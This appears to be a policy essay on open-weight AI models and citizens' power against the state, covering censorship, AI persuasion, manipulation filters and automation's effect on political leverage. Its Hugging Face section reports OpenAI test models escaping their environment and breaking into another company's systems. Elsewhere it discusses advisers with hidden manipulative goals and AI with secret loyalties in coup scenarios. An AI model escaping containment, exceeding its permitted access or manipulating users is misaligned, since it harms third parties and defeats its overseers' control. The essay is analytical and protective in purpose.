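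Sealed servers are a good compromise on privacy, because they give people a far more capable model in exchange for some extra trust. They protect people much less against being cut off, since the host can still close their accounts.

### Omissions in the weights

A downloaded model is safe from an order like the one that suspended Fable 5, but it keeps any omissions and distortions its maker introduced. This matters because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public.

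In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the non-Chinese models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions.

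False answers are harder for users to notice than refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Most of the models in the study date from 2023, but DeepSeek's is from 2025.

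How much a model censors can depend heavily on the language of the question. In a separate evaluation, NIST found Kimi K2 Thinking about as heavily censored in Chinese as any Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The people the Chinese government most wants to control would therefore get the most restricted version.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, on requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Versions of each request differed only in the cities and the word for the government, which placed it in China, the United States or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request was about China. They also refused requests for help organizing people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion,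 even when the people wanted to support the government.

This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that might lead to collective action. It also counts against the rifle comparison, because citizens who want to resist a government usually have to organize, and a model that will discuss a bad policy but not help plan a petition against it doesn't give them the help they need most.

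The evidence that Chinese models are unusually strict about politics in general is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but randomly assigning the models' nationalities would produce a difference at least that large about 24 percent of the time.

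### Filters on the server and habits in the model

Running a model at home avoids any filter on the developer's servers, but the model may still refuse because it was trained to. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Whether a model refused depended partly on which company's server handled the request.

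Running a model at home avoids the server's filter but doesn't remove behavior trained into the weights. Liu and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of filtering and training, but they found extra refusals on Chinese subjects even among open-weight models.

Political training may also affect non-political work. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that are sensitive in China. This could be an accidental effect of training rather than sabotage, but in either case a programmer working for a Tibetan charity, for example, would be more likely to get flawed code.

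American models have related problems. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about online speech, led a test of ten commercial models, run from Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes applied the speech restrictions of countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand to users who did not live there. As a precaution, users can ask models from several countries the same question. Downloaded models make this easy, because they cost nothing to keep and nobody can later make them all give the same answer.

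### Can others retrain the model?

People can fine-tune an open model if they don't like how it answers. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on which the original followed the Chinese government's line.

Later results are mixed on how well this works. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model whose output stated that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China. The output of a model that others had distilled from it stated that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities." But *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official guidance.

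Both findings could be right, because refusals are easier to fix than slant. A developer can collect questions that a model refuses and train it on good answers. To correct a slant, the developer first has to notice it, and a missing fact or a favorable choice of words is easy to overlook. NIST's 2025 tests found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did, but the testers had to know those narratives in advance to count them. Whoever retrains the model can also add their own slant.

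Most users will never retrain a model, but they can benefit from retraining because one competent group can publish a corrected model for everyone to download. This is probably the strongest argument for open weights as a protection against censorship, though it depends on users trusting the people who made the corrections.

### How well AI persuades

A manipulator wants to change what people believe or do, often without their noticing. The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive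 conversation.

Under average conditions, a conversation moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who were initially opposed by 26.5. About 30 percent of the factual claims made with that combination were inaccurate. A chat with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a message of about 200 words, and between 36 and 42 percent of the chat's effect remained a month later.

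Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much compute added about 1.6 points, and further training for persuasion sometimes added more. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to never added more than one point.

The results for small open models are therefore worrying. The persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. At each turn it wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. But the second model was a retrained version of GPT-4o, so the experiment does not show that the whole system would work on a laptop. It does suggest that a small political group or a scammer could afford a persuasive model.

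*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. The models seem to have won by saying more, writing almost 300 words per reply and making about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

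Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would have trouble getting voters to argue with a chatbot for that long, but a company could do it through an assistant that people already consult every day.

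### An agent on the user's side

A personal filter is a second model that watches a conversation and privately warns the user when the other party seems to be manipulating them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 120 people who used an AI adviser to help them make decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. Some of the advisers had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. These advisers achieved their goal 65.4 percent of the time without the filter and 30.4 percent with it.

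The filter also made people suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. This matters because most conversations are probably honest. If a share *p* of conversations is manipulative, the filter prevents more bad decisions than it spoils good ones only when:

35.0 × *p* > 8.6 × (1 − *p*)

The filter would break even, preventing one bad decision for each good one it changed, if about 20 percent of conversations were manipulative. If only 50 in 1,000 were, it would prevent about 17 bad decisions and change about 82 good ones. Using it may still be worthwhile if the bad decisions do much more harm, and some of the changes did little harm. For example, people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder often offered it the specific files it needed instead. But a filter that is always on would need to raise far fewer false alarms than this one.

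*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 150 people, found a smaller effect. An animated dog barked when a chatbot used tricks such as flattery or favoring a brand. People followed the chatbot's slanted suggestions 71.7 percent of the time without the dog and 53.7 percent with it. The dog was the only one of four designs that clearly worked. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them type a reply to each warning significantly reduced how often they complied. Most participants never reported a manipulative message themselves, so the warnings seem to have changed what they did without making them better at spotting tricks.

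A simple warning may provide much of the benefit of filtering software. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short paragraph explaining that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut political persuasion by about 48 percent. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. Because a warning doesn't require a graphics card, future trials should compare filters with a plain warning before crediting the software.

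### Can a small filter catch a strong persuader?

A local filter will usually be weaker than a persuader running in a data center. In the trial with 120 people, the filter was an older model than the manipulative adviser. Wachowiak and colleagues then ran thousands of simulated conversations in which another AI model took the place of the user:

| Filter | How often the manipulator succeeded |
|---|---|
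| None | 34.7% |
| As weak as the model it protected | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| As strong as the manipulator | 10.8% |

Even a weak filter gave most of the protection. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, was among the best at stopping manipulation without discouraging honest advice. This makes sense because a filter only has to detect that an adviser keeps steering the conversation toward one fund, which is easier than winning the argument. *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation* (2025) similarly found that larger models were not much better at spotting manipulation in written conversations, while fine-tuning improved a smaller one.

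These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the filter would work in practice. AI models are a poor substitute for people, and Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single model predicted human decisions well. The manipulators also hadn't trained against the filter. Because its weights are public, a real manipulator could download it and practice until its messages no longer set off a warning, an advantage that a secret filter would not give. The user might not update the filter for months.

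Some kinds of persuasion will also be harder to filter. A small model may detect flattery or pressure, but it would have difficulty checking 37 factual claims, and an argument can be slanted even when all its claims are true. It might work better for the filter to shorten long replies and slow them down, since models lost their advantage over coached debaters when researchers forced them to write like people. Nobody in these trials tested such a filter. A filter also covers only what passes through the user's device, which excludes television, schools and conversations with neighbors.

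None of the filters in these trials ran on the participants' own computers. The researchers hosted the watchdog's model, which has 70 billion parameters, too many to fit in the memory of a top consumer graphics card even when each is stored in 4 bits.

### One person's setup

In April 2026, Buterin described what it takes to run AI privately. He tried two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters, on three machines. The table shows their speeds in tokens per second.

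| Machine | 35 billion | 122 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an NVIDIA 5090 chip (24 GB) | 90 | does not run |
| Laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro chip (128 GB) | 51 | 18 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark desktop computer (128 GB) | 60 | 22 |

Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens per second too slow to be worth using, which rules out the larger model on all three machines. The account includes no prices, but the desktop version of the 5090 card alone cost about $5,000 in September, as much as 21 years of a $20-a-month subscription. Buterin suggests that people who cannot afford such a machine buy one with friends and connect to it over the internet.

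Setting up the software takes considerable skill. Buterin runs NixOS, a version of Linux that users configure by editing a file, and starts the agent from a command line in a sandbox that limits which files it can see. One popular program could not fit the 35-billion-parameter model onto the graphics chip, but another could. To connect the agent to email and the messaging service Signal, Buterin wrote a program that lets it read messages but requires a person to approve any message it sends to others. Buterin also keeps about a terabyte of reference material on disk to send fewer questions to search engines. Even so, Buterin begins the account by warning readers not to copy the setup and assume it is secure.

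The local model wrote a flashcard app and the game Snake on the first try, but it made elementary mistakes, such as giving the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km instead of 2,768 km. When it repeatedly failed at a difficult piece of cryptographic code, Buterin gave the problem to Claude, which solved it at once. He considers even weaker laptops good enough for transcription, translation and summaries.

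So even Buterin, a wealthy programmer who treats privacy as essential, uses a closed model for the hardest work. As a compromise, he prefers that the local model handle everything it can and remove private details before asking a stronger model for help. This would protect the user's secrets fairly well, but the user would still depend on the closed model's owner for the hardest tasks.

### How many people do this?

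Reliable figures for how many people run models at home are hard to find. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times, and a person may download a model and never use it. The counts also vary widely between models. According to NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The developer surveys mentioned earlier include many people who rent open models from a host instead of running them at home.

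Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Probably far fewer regularly use a local model instead, because of the cost and skill needed to run one.

The small number of users matters less for privacy than for protection against manipulation. A journalist who uses a local model to read leaked documents keeps them from AI companies even if nobody else does the same. But an election depends on everybody's vote, so if 2 percent of voters used a filter that halved the effect of AI persuasion on them, the total effect would fall by only 1 percent. Orchinik and Rand's warning could reach far more people, but the companies that run the chatbots would have to agree to display it, or a government would have to make them.

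## Does wide access protect people or invite state control?

A manipulation filter protects only the person who runs it. In the essay Meta published, Zuckerberg makes a larger claim about computer security, that strong AI makes everyone safer once everyone has it. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligence for hacking, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix weaknesses, making all systems more secure than they are today. He compares this to open-source software, which he considers more secure because more people can look for its flaws.

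David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, rejects this in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. He compares it to the gun-rights slogan that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun, which he calls an ideological principle rather than an evidence-based way to reduce harm. Strategists spent careers working out how two nuclear powers could deter each other, and Wroe doubts that 8.3 billion people with powerful AI would settle into a stable balance. Even if they did, serious damage could come first.

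The gun comparison is incomplete because repairing a software flaw closes it to every attacker, including the state, while a second gun doesn't make anyone bulletproof. Police and intelligence agencies break into phones through flaws that the manufacturer hasn't fixed, so every repair makes this harder for them too. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore stronger than Wroe allows, provided that people fix the flaws that AI finds.

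### From finding a flaw to fixing it

When a model finds a flaw, a defender still has to report it, the software's maintainers have to write a fix, and users have to install it. An attacker can skip all of this and needs only one flaw that is still open. If *r* flaws remain and the attacker has a chance *q* of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and *q* is 10 percent. After defenders fix 990 of them, the attacker still has a 65 percent chance of finding a way in. After they fix 999, the chance is 10 percent. Most of the protection comes from the last few repairs. This helps explain why Zuckerberg's strongest claim is about a future in which AI makes most of the world's code verifiably secure.

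AI has made finding security flaws much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reports that the standard public catalog had added more than 100,000 new flaws that year by mid-November.

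Repairs are much slower. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. On November 2 it showed:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to how fixes are counted. The 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed," while the 629 include every patch that maintainers released, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

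Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The ratio is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic added more than 4,600 entries to the ledger after early September, which left many maintainers little time. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. But the ratio still suggests that a head start helps less than it seems. Open models had largely caught up with Mythos Preview's hacking ability by late September, when most of these flaws were still unpatched.

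Too few people are available to do the work. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and many of the maintainers are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the first 34 that Stenberg examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. If everyone could scan curl with a strong model, Stenberg would get many more reports but have no more time to review them. Careful checking before reporting seems to help. Cornelißen's own small project reported 120 flaws, each with evidence that a maintainer could reproduce, and Cornelißen says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them.

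A patch also does nothing until users install it. A Moody's study found that the median time to patch flaws attackers are already exploiting is 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The security company Rapid7 found that attackers began using high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The two studies measured different flaws, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that attackers often have about twelve weeks to use a flaw before it is patched.

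So far, attackers have used only a small part of the flaws researchers have found. Cisco's security unit, Talos, counted 105 percent more published flaws than a year earlier, but additions to the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used rose only 37 percent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic.

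These small shares are less reassuring than they seem, because the harm to victims depends on how many flaws are exploited. Talos's figures show that the exploited share fell by about a third, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by more than a third. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found a larger rise in exploitation, of almost 100 percent. Talos expects the surge in new flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. That would support Zuckerberg's view of the long run and Wroe's view of the years before it.

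Most citizens get security fixes through automatic updates. A phone's owner benefits when someone competent finds and fixes a flaw, whether or not the owner also has a strong AI model. Computer security therefore requires only that defenders have strong AI, not that Zuckerberg's "everyone" does, but it is difficult to decide who counts as a defender.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network and reached some internal data and credentials. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been running an internal test of the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, and had reduced their tendency to refuse for the test. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that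 would help them with the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the defenders first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers and did in hours what would usually take days. The log and the credentials it mentioned never left the company's systems. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already using its own open models for containment and forensic work when the two companies made contact.

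So defenders relied on an open-weight model to investigate the attack. Hugging Face also used AI to detect it but didn't name the model, and it didn't credit any model with the repairs. Some accounts go further. Zuckerberg writes that Hugging Face used open models "to patch vulnerabilities," and Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese model also helped detect the attack.

The incident is good evidence that defenders need a model that nobody can deny them access to. It is weaker evidence that defenders win, since the intruders had moved through several internal systems over a weekend before Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze the log. Hugging Face also had servers and security engineers, which most victims don't.

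OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders wider use of its models. The program could work well for a known company attacked by criminals. But a newspaper that suspected its own government of breaking into its systems would have to ask for help from a company that may be under that government's authority, whereas it could use an open model without asking anyone.

### The biological exception

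Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his balance-of-power strategy. Wroe argues that if the most dangerous use needs an exception, the strategy can't be very reliable for hacking either.

The essay largely supports the first point. Zuckerberg doesn't claim that giving everyone a superintelligent biologist would make people safe from biological attack. He wants AI companies to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, and governments to restrict the production and distribution of harmful materials and approve new treatments faster. He notes that biological attacks have been possible for decades but rare, perhaps because they are less profitable than hacking. He would change the strategy if AI began to cause harm, but he expects wider access to science to reduce the danger eventually.

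Wroe's second point doesn't follow. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its passwords, but nobody can bring back people killed in an epidemic, so we can reasonably rely on repair for computers and on prevention for disease. But some harms from hacking are permanent too. If the police copy a dissident's contacts, patching the software a week later doesn't protect the people on the list.

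Peace Magazine's *Shall We Democratize AI?* (2026) records a debate about the same difference. Brian von Herzen, a technologist, wanted communities to have their own AI so they could "bring a gun to a gunfight." Metta Spencer, the moderator, replied that an AI in the local library would do nothing to stop a virus released in Toronto. Von Herzen pointed out that many graduate students understand the physics of nuclear weapons, yet safeguards have kept most people from building one. Spencer answered that these safeguards work because fissile material, unlike published weights, is scarce.

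Spencer is right about weights, but a biological attacker also needs laboratory materials, which governments can restrict. Hacking requires no comparable materials. AI companies' built-in safeguards are a weaker protection, because anyone with an open-weight model can remove them. If a company can't make a model's biological knowledge safe any other way, it may have to keep the weights private. Zuckerberg's exception would then limit which models Meta itself could publish.

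### After the first disaster

Even if defenders would eventually win, voters may demand restrictions first. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and "then everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI." Alexander thinks people resist even small sacrifices to prepare for a threat but overreact once it arrives, as they did after September 11.

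Alexander expects the same with biological weapons. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed nobody, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack that kills two people would therefore probably come first and lead to a ban. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

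Alexander takes some comfort from this, because a ban would come before anything worse. But a ban would be a defeat for people who want open weights as protection from the state. Orwell's rifle strengthened the public because many people could use it, whereas misuse of AI by a few could give the state a reason to restrict everybody, and the state wouldn't have to defeat anyone to do so. It would probably exempt its own agencies. It might also require hosting companies to identify their customers, and such powers can long outlast an emergency. For example, the mass collection of phone records under the Patriot Act continued until 2015. Citizens could then end up weaker against the state than if nobody had released the models.

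The events of 2026 are a poor test of this prediction because nobody died in the Hugging Face attack and the attackers were closed models. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, notes the irony that the US was considering a ban on open-weight AI just as an open model was helping Hugging Face. No general ban had followed by early December.

### The case against a ban

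Supporters of open weights reply that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI." A ban would remove few private copies, so determined criminals would keep theirs. This is a good argument that a ban would do little for safety, but it offers citizens little comfort. Most people would obey the ban, and if many others quietly broke it, the police could choose whom to charge. They could search an activist's laptop for a forbidden model and ignore the same file on a government supporter's laptop.

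Closed models can do harm too, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The US government suspended Fable 5, also a closed model, without waiting for a disaster. Keeping weights private would therefore not remove the danger or the pretext for state control, but it would let the developer correct or withdraw a model.

A fair case for a ban also has to show that open release adds harm:

added harm = harm with the release − harm without it

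Releasing an open model adds no risk if an attacker could have done the same harm with a closed model, an older open one or a textbook. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from the developer of GLM-5.2, want to weigh the benefits of openness against the risk a release adds. They think most misuse of the largest open models will come from well-resourced attackers, because these models need so much hardware. That reduces the danger from lone criminals, but it also means few citizens can run such models in their own defense.

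This test can also be too lenient. If each new release adds 10 percent to the harm that was possible before it, each increase looks modest, but after ten releases the total is 2.6 times as high. The evidence may also come too late. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety.

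They propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how well its developer can show that the risks are under control. Wroe similarly wants accountable, elected governments to regulate AI, and denies that anyone is proposing unlimited access for governments and very little for everyone else. The contrast is less clear in practice, since even Zuckerberg suggests that the US government might get "some period of advantage" with advanced systems.

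Still, rules that legislators debate before a disaster, and that developers can challenge in court, would probably leave people with more access than a ban passed the week after a disaster. But such rules would also let officials decide which models people may have, so an unaccountable government would decide which models its opponents may have.

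## Citizens' leverage when AI replaces their labor

Whether a government bans open models or allows them, it still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the police and the army. Rulers who need people usually have to give them something in return. This leverage may have protected ordinary people more than any weapon they kept at home. Rifles increased it, because states had to recruit, pay and persuade large numbers of people to carry them. AI could eventually do the work of soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and citizens could then have nothing the state needs, even if they owned excellent models.

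### What rulers need from people

Rulers depend on citizens for taxes, labor, enforcement and consent, so citizens can put pressure on them by withholding these. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of what people value in modern states, including public schools and broad voting rights, grew out of this dependence.

A government that lives on income tax collects more when its people are skilled and well paid, so it has a selfish reason to educate them and keep the courts reliable. If AI systems produced most of the economy's output, the government could collect most of its money from a few companies. Strikes by dockworkers and power-station crews, which a government can't ignore today, would also lose their force if machines already did that work.

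Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which the need for human enforcers limits rulers. A government has to avoid enraging its police and soldiers, or the part of the population they come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Officers can also refuse a particular order. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day.

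Consent matters because most people obey most laws with no officer nearby, and a state that had to force everyone to pay their taxes could hardly function. Machines could reduce the need for consent by making force easier to apply, for example by detecting every unpaid tax bill and sending out the penalty.

A ruler can stop having one of these needs and still have the others. Enforcement probably matters most, because a ruler with obedient police can force people to work and pay taxes, and money is little help to a ruler whose police no longer obey.

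### How many enforcers have to obey

A small model shows what automation does to the power of refusal. Suppose a ruler employs 100,000 police officers and soldiers and needs the work of 60,000 of them to survive a wave of protests. If machines do a share *a* of that work, then:

people who must obey = 60,000 × (1 − *a*)

Suppose also that the ruler has $600 million to divide among the people who must obey.

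| Share of work automated | People who must obey | Share of the force that must refuse to stop the ruler | Bonus for each person who obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | more than 40% | $10,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 | more than 70% | $20,000 |
| 90% | 6,000 | more than 94% | $100,000 |
| 99% | 600 | more than 99.4% | $1,000,000 |

Even a small amount of automation can change the outcome. If 45 percent of the force refuses, the 55,000 people who remain are too few to keep the ruler in power. But if machines do 10 percent of the work, the ruler needs only 54,000 people and survives the same refusal.

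The ruler can also be choosier about whom to hire. If only one person in a thousand supports the government in a country of 10 million, the government has 10,000 supporters, which is too few to fill 60,000 posts but more than enough to fill 6,000.

The model assumes that the machines work and do what the ruler wants. It also treats all enforcers alike. But the last 600 would probably be the technicians who run the machines, and one of them might be able to disable a thousand drones. Some leverage would therefore pass from many ordinary soldiers to a few specialists. These specialists would protect the public only if they sympathized with it, and the ruler could pay them well and watch them closely.

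A citizen's own AI model might help officers coordinate a refusal or help someone find a flaw in the machines, but it doesn't directly make the ruler need more people.

### Four accounts of how people could lose leverage

Garfinkel (2021) observes in *Is democracy a fad?* that states are about five thousand years old and that nearly all were dictatorships until the past two centuries. To explain the change, Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who ask what elites stand to lose by accepting democracy and by refusing it. Industry gave the rich less to fear from voters, because a car factory is harder to divide among the poor than farmland, and more to fear from a revolt, because it came with crowded cities and mass armies.

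Full automation would reverse both effects. Strikes and draft resistance would be pointless, and revolt would be less of a threat if machines could put down protests. The rich would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class of people living on welfare might vote to take much of their wealth, and taking it would disrupt production less than it would today. Garfinkel would bet against democracy over a span of centuries, but warns against trusting any theory of why it spread.

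Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, are more concerned with investment in people than with revolt. Governments build schools and companies pay high salaries partly because they profit from productive people. If AI does the work better, that profit disappears. A common objection is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that this may well be true, but nobody with money will have a reason to fund the school.

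They also give an ancient parallel to Orwell's rule. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth spread more widely. Open-weight models are also cheap, but unlike iron weapons, they don't need a great many people to use them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens can lose their leverage over the state without anyone seeking power over them. A ministry replaces slow officials with AI because the service improves, and a country automates its army because its rival has. Each decision may be sensible and even popular, but together they remove the people whose cooperation kept the state in check. Solving one problem can also worsen another. If the state taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost a job, those people keep an income but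 depend on the state more than it depends on them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could deliberately seize power. It identifies three risks: AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to AI that is good at planning, hacking or weapons design. Plotters have always needed many collaborators, any of whom could refuse or expose the plot. AI could replace those collaborators long before it replaced most workers, so a coup could succeed while nearly everyone still had a job.

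Open weights make exclusive access to AI harder to keep, which helps against a small group of plotters. But they don't give a government a reason to fund schools, and by making automation cheaper they may speed up the gradual loss of citizens' leverage.

All four accounts depend on AI becoming far more capable than it is now. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques gradual scenarios including Kulveit and colleagues', points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The coup scenario needs less progress than the others because the plotters only have to automate the jobs that matter to a coup.

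### What oil did to governments

No country has yet automated its workforce, so Drago and Laine look for evidence in rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from their people's work. These governments can pay officials and soldiers without taxing people much. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for ordinary countries to start relying on AI companies for revenue the way these two rely on oil.

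Oil wealth has had very different results in different countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

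Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who find that autocrats share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, had fought a rebellion in the south. This suggests that oil let the sultan do without taxpayers, but he still had reason to fear the public. AI could in principle remove that fear too, which would make it worse than oil for ordinary people. Drago and Laine expect automated surveillance and cheap armed drones to remove it.

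Norway shows that a government can be rich in oil and still answer to its people. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for every citizen. But Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own earlier history, going back to 1800, and found no sign that depending on resources made them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the damage began in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the danger depends on who collects the money. AI income now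 goes mainly to private companies, most of them American, so the American government can tax it, while most other governments have no comparable source.

Democracies have also proved durable. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that economic development and competition between parties have protected them, and that most episodes of democratic decline stopped short of a breakdown. It predicts few new autocracies "absent permissive material conditions," but automation might create such conditions. Every rich democracy in the study still needed its people to work, so the record can't show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed their labor.

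Retired people provide a little evidence that citizens can keep legal power after they stop being economically useful. Most don't work or serve in the army, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them because they vote. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and human officials count their votes and pay their pensions. It is less certain that a whole population could rely on votes alone.

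### Will people still have jobs?

In his essay for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg predicts that employment will grow over time, rejecting the premise that people will stop being useful. He argues that people have always found new problems to work on, noting that 90 percent of them were farmers before the industrial revolution. He expects small groups with AI agents to run sizable companies, and new occupations to emerge, such as designing custom toys and building game worlds. He concedes that people will have a much harder time if companies that focus on automating office work take the lead.

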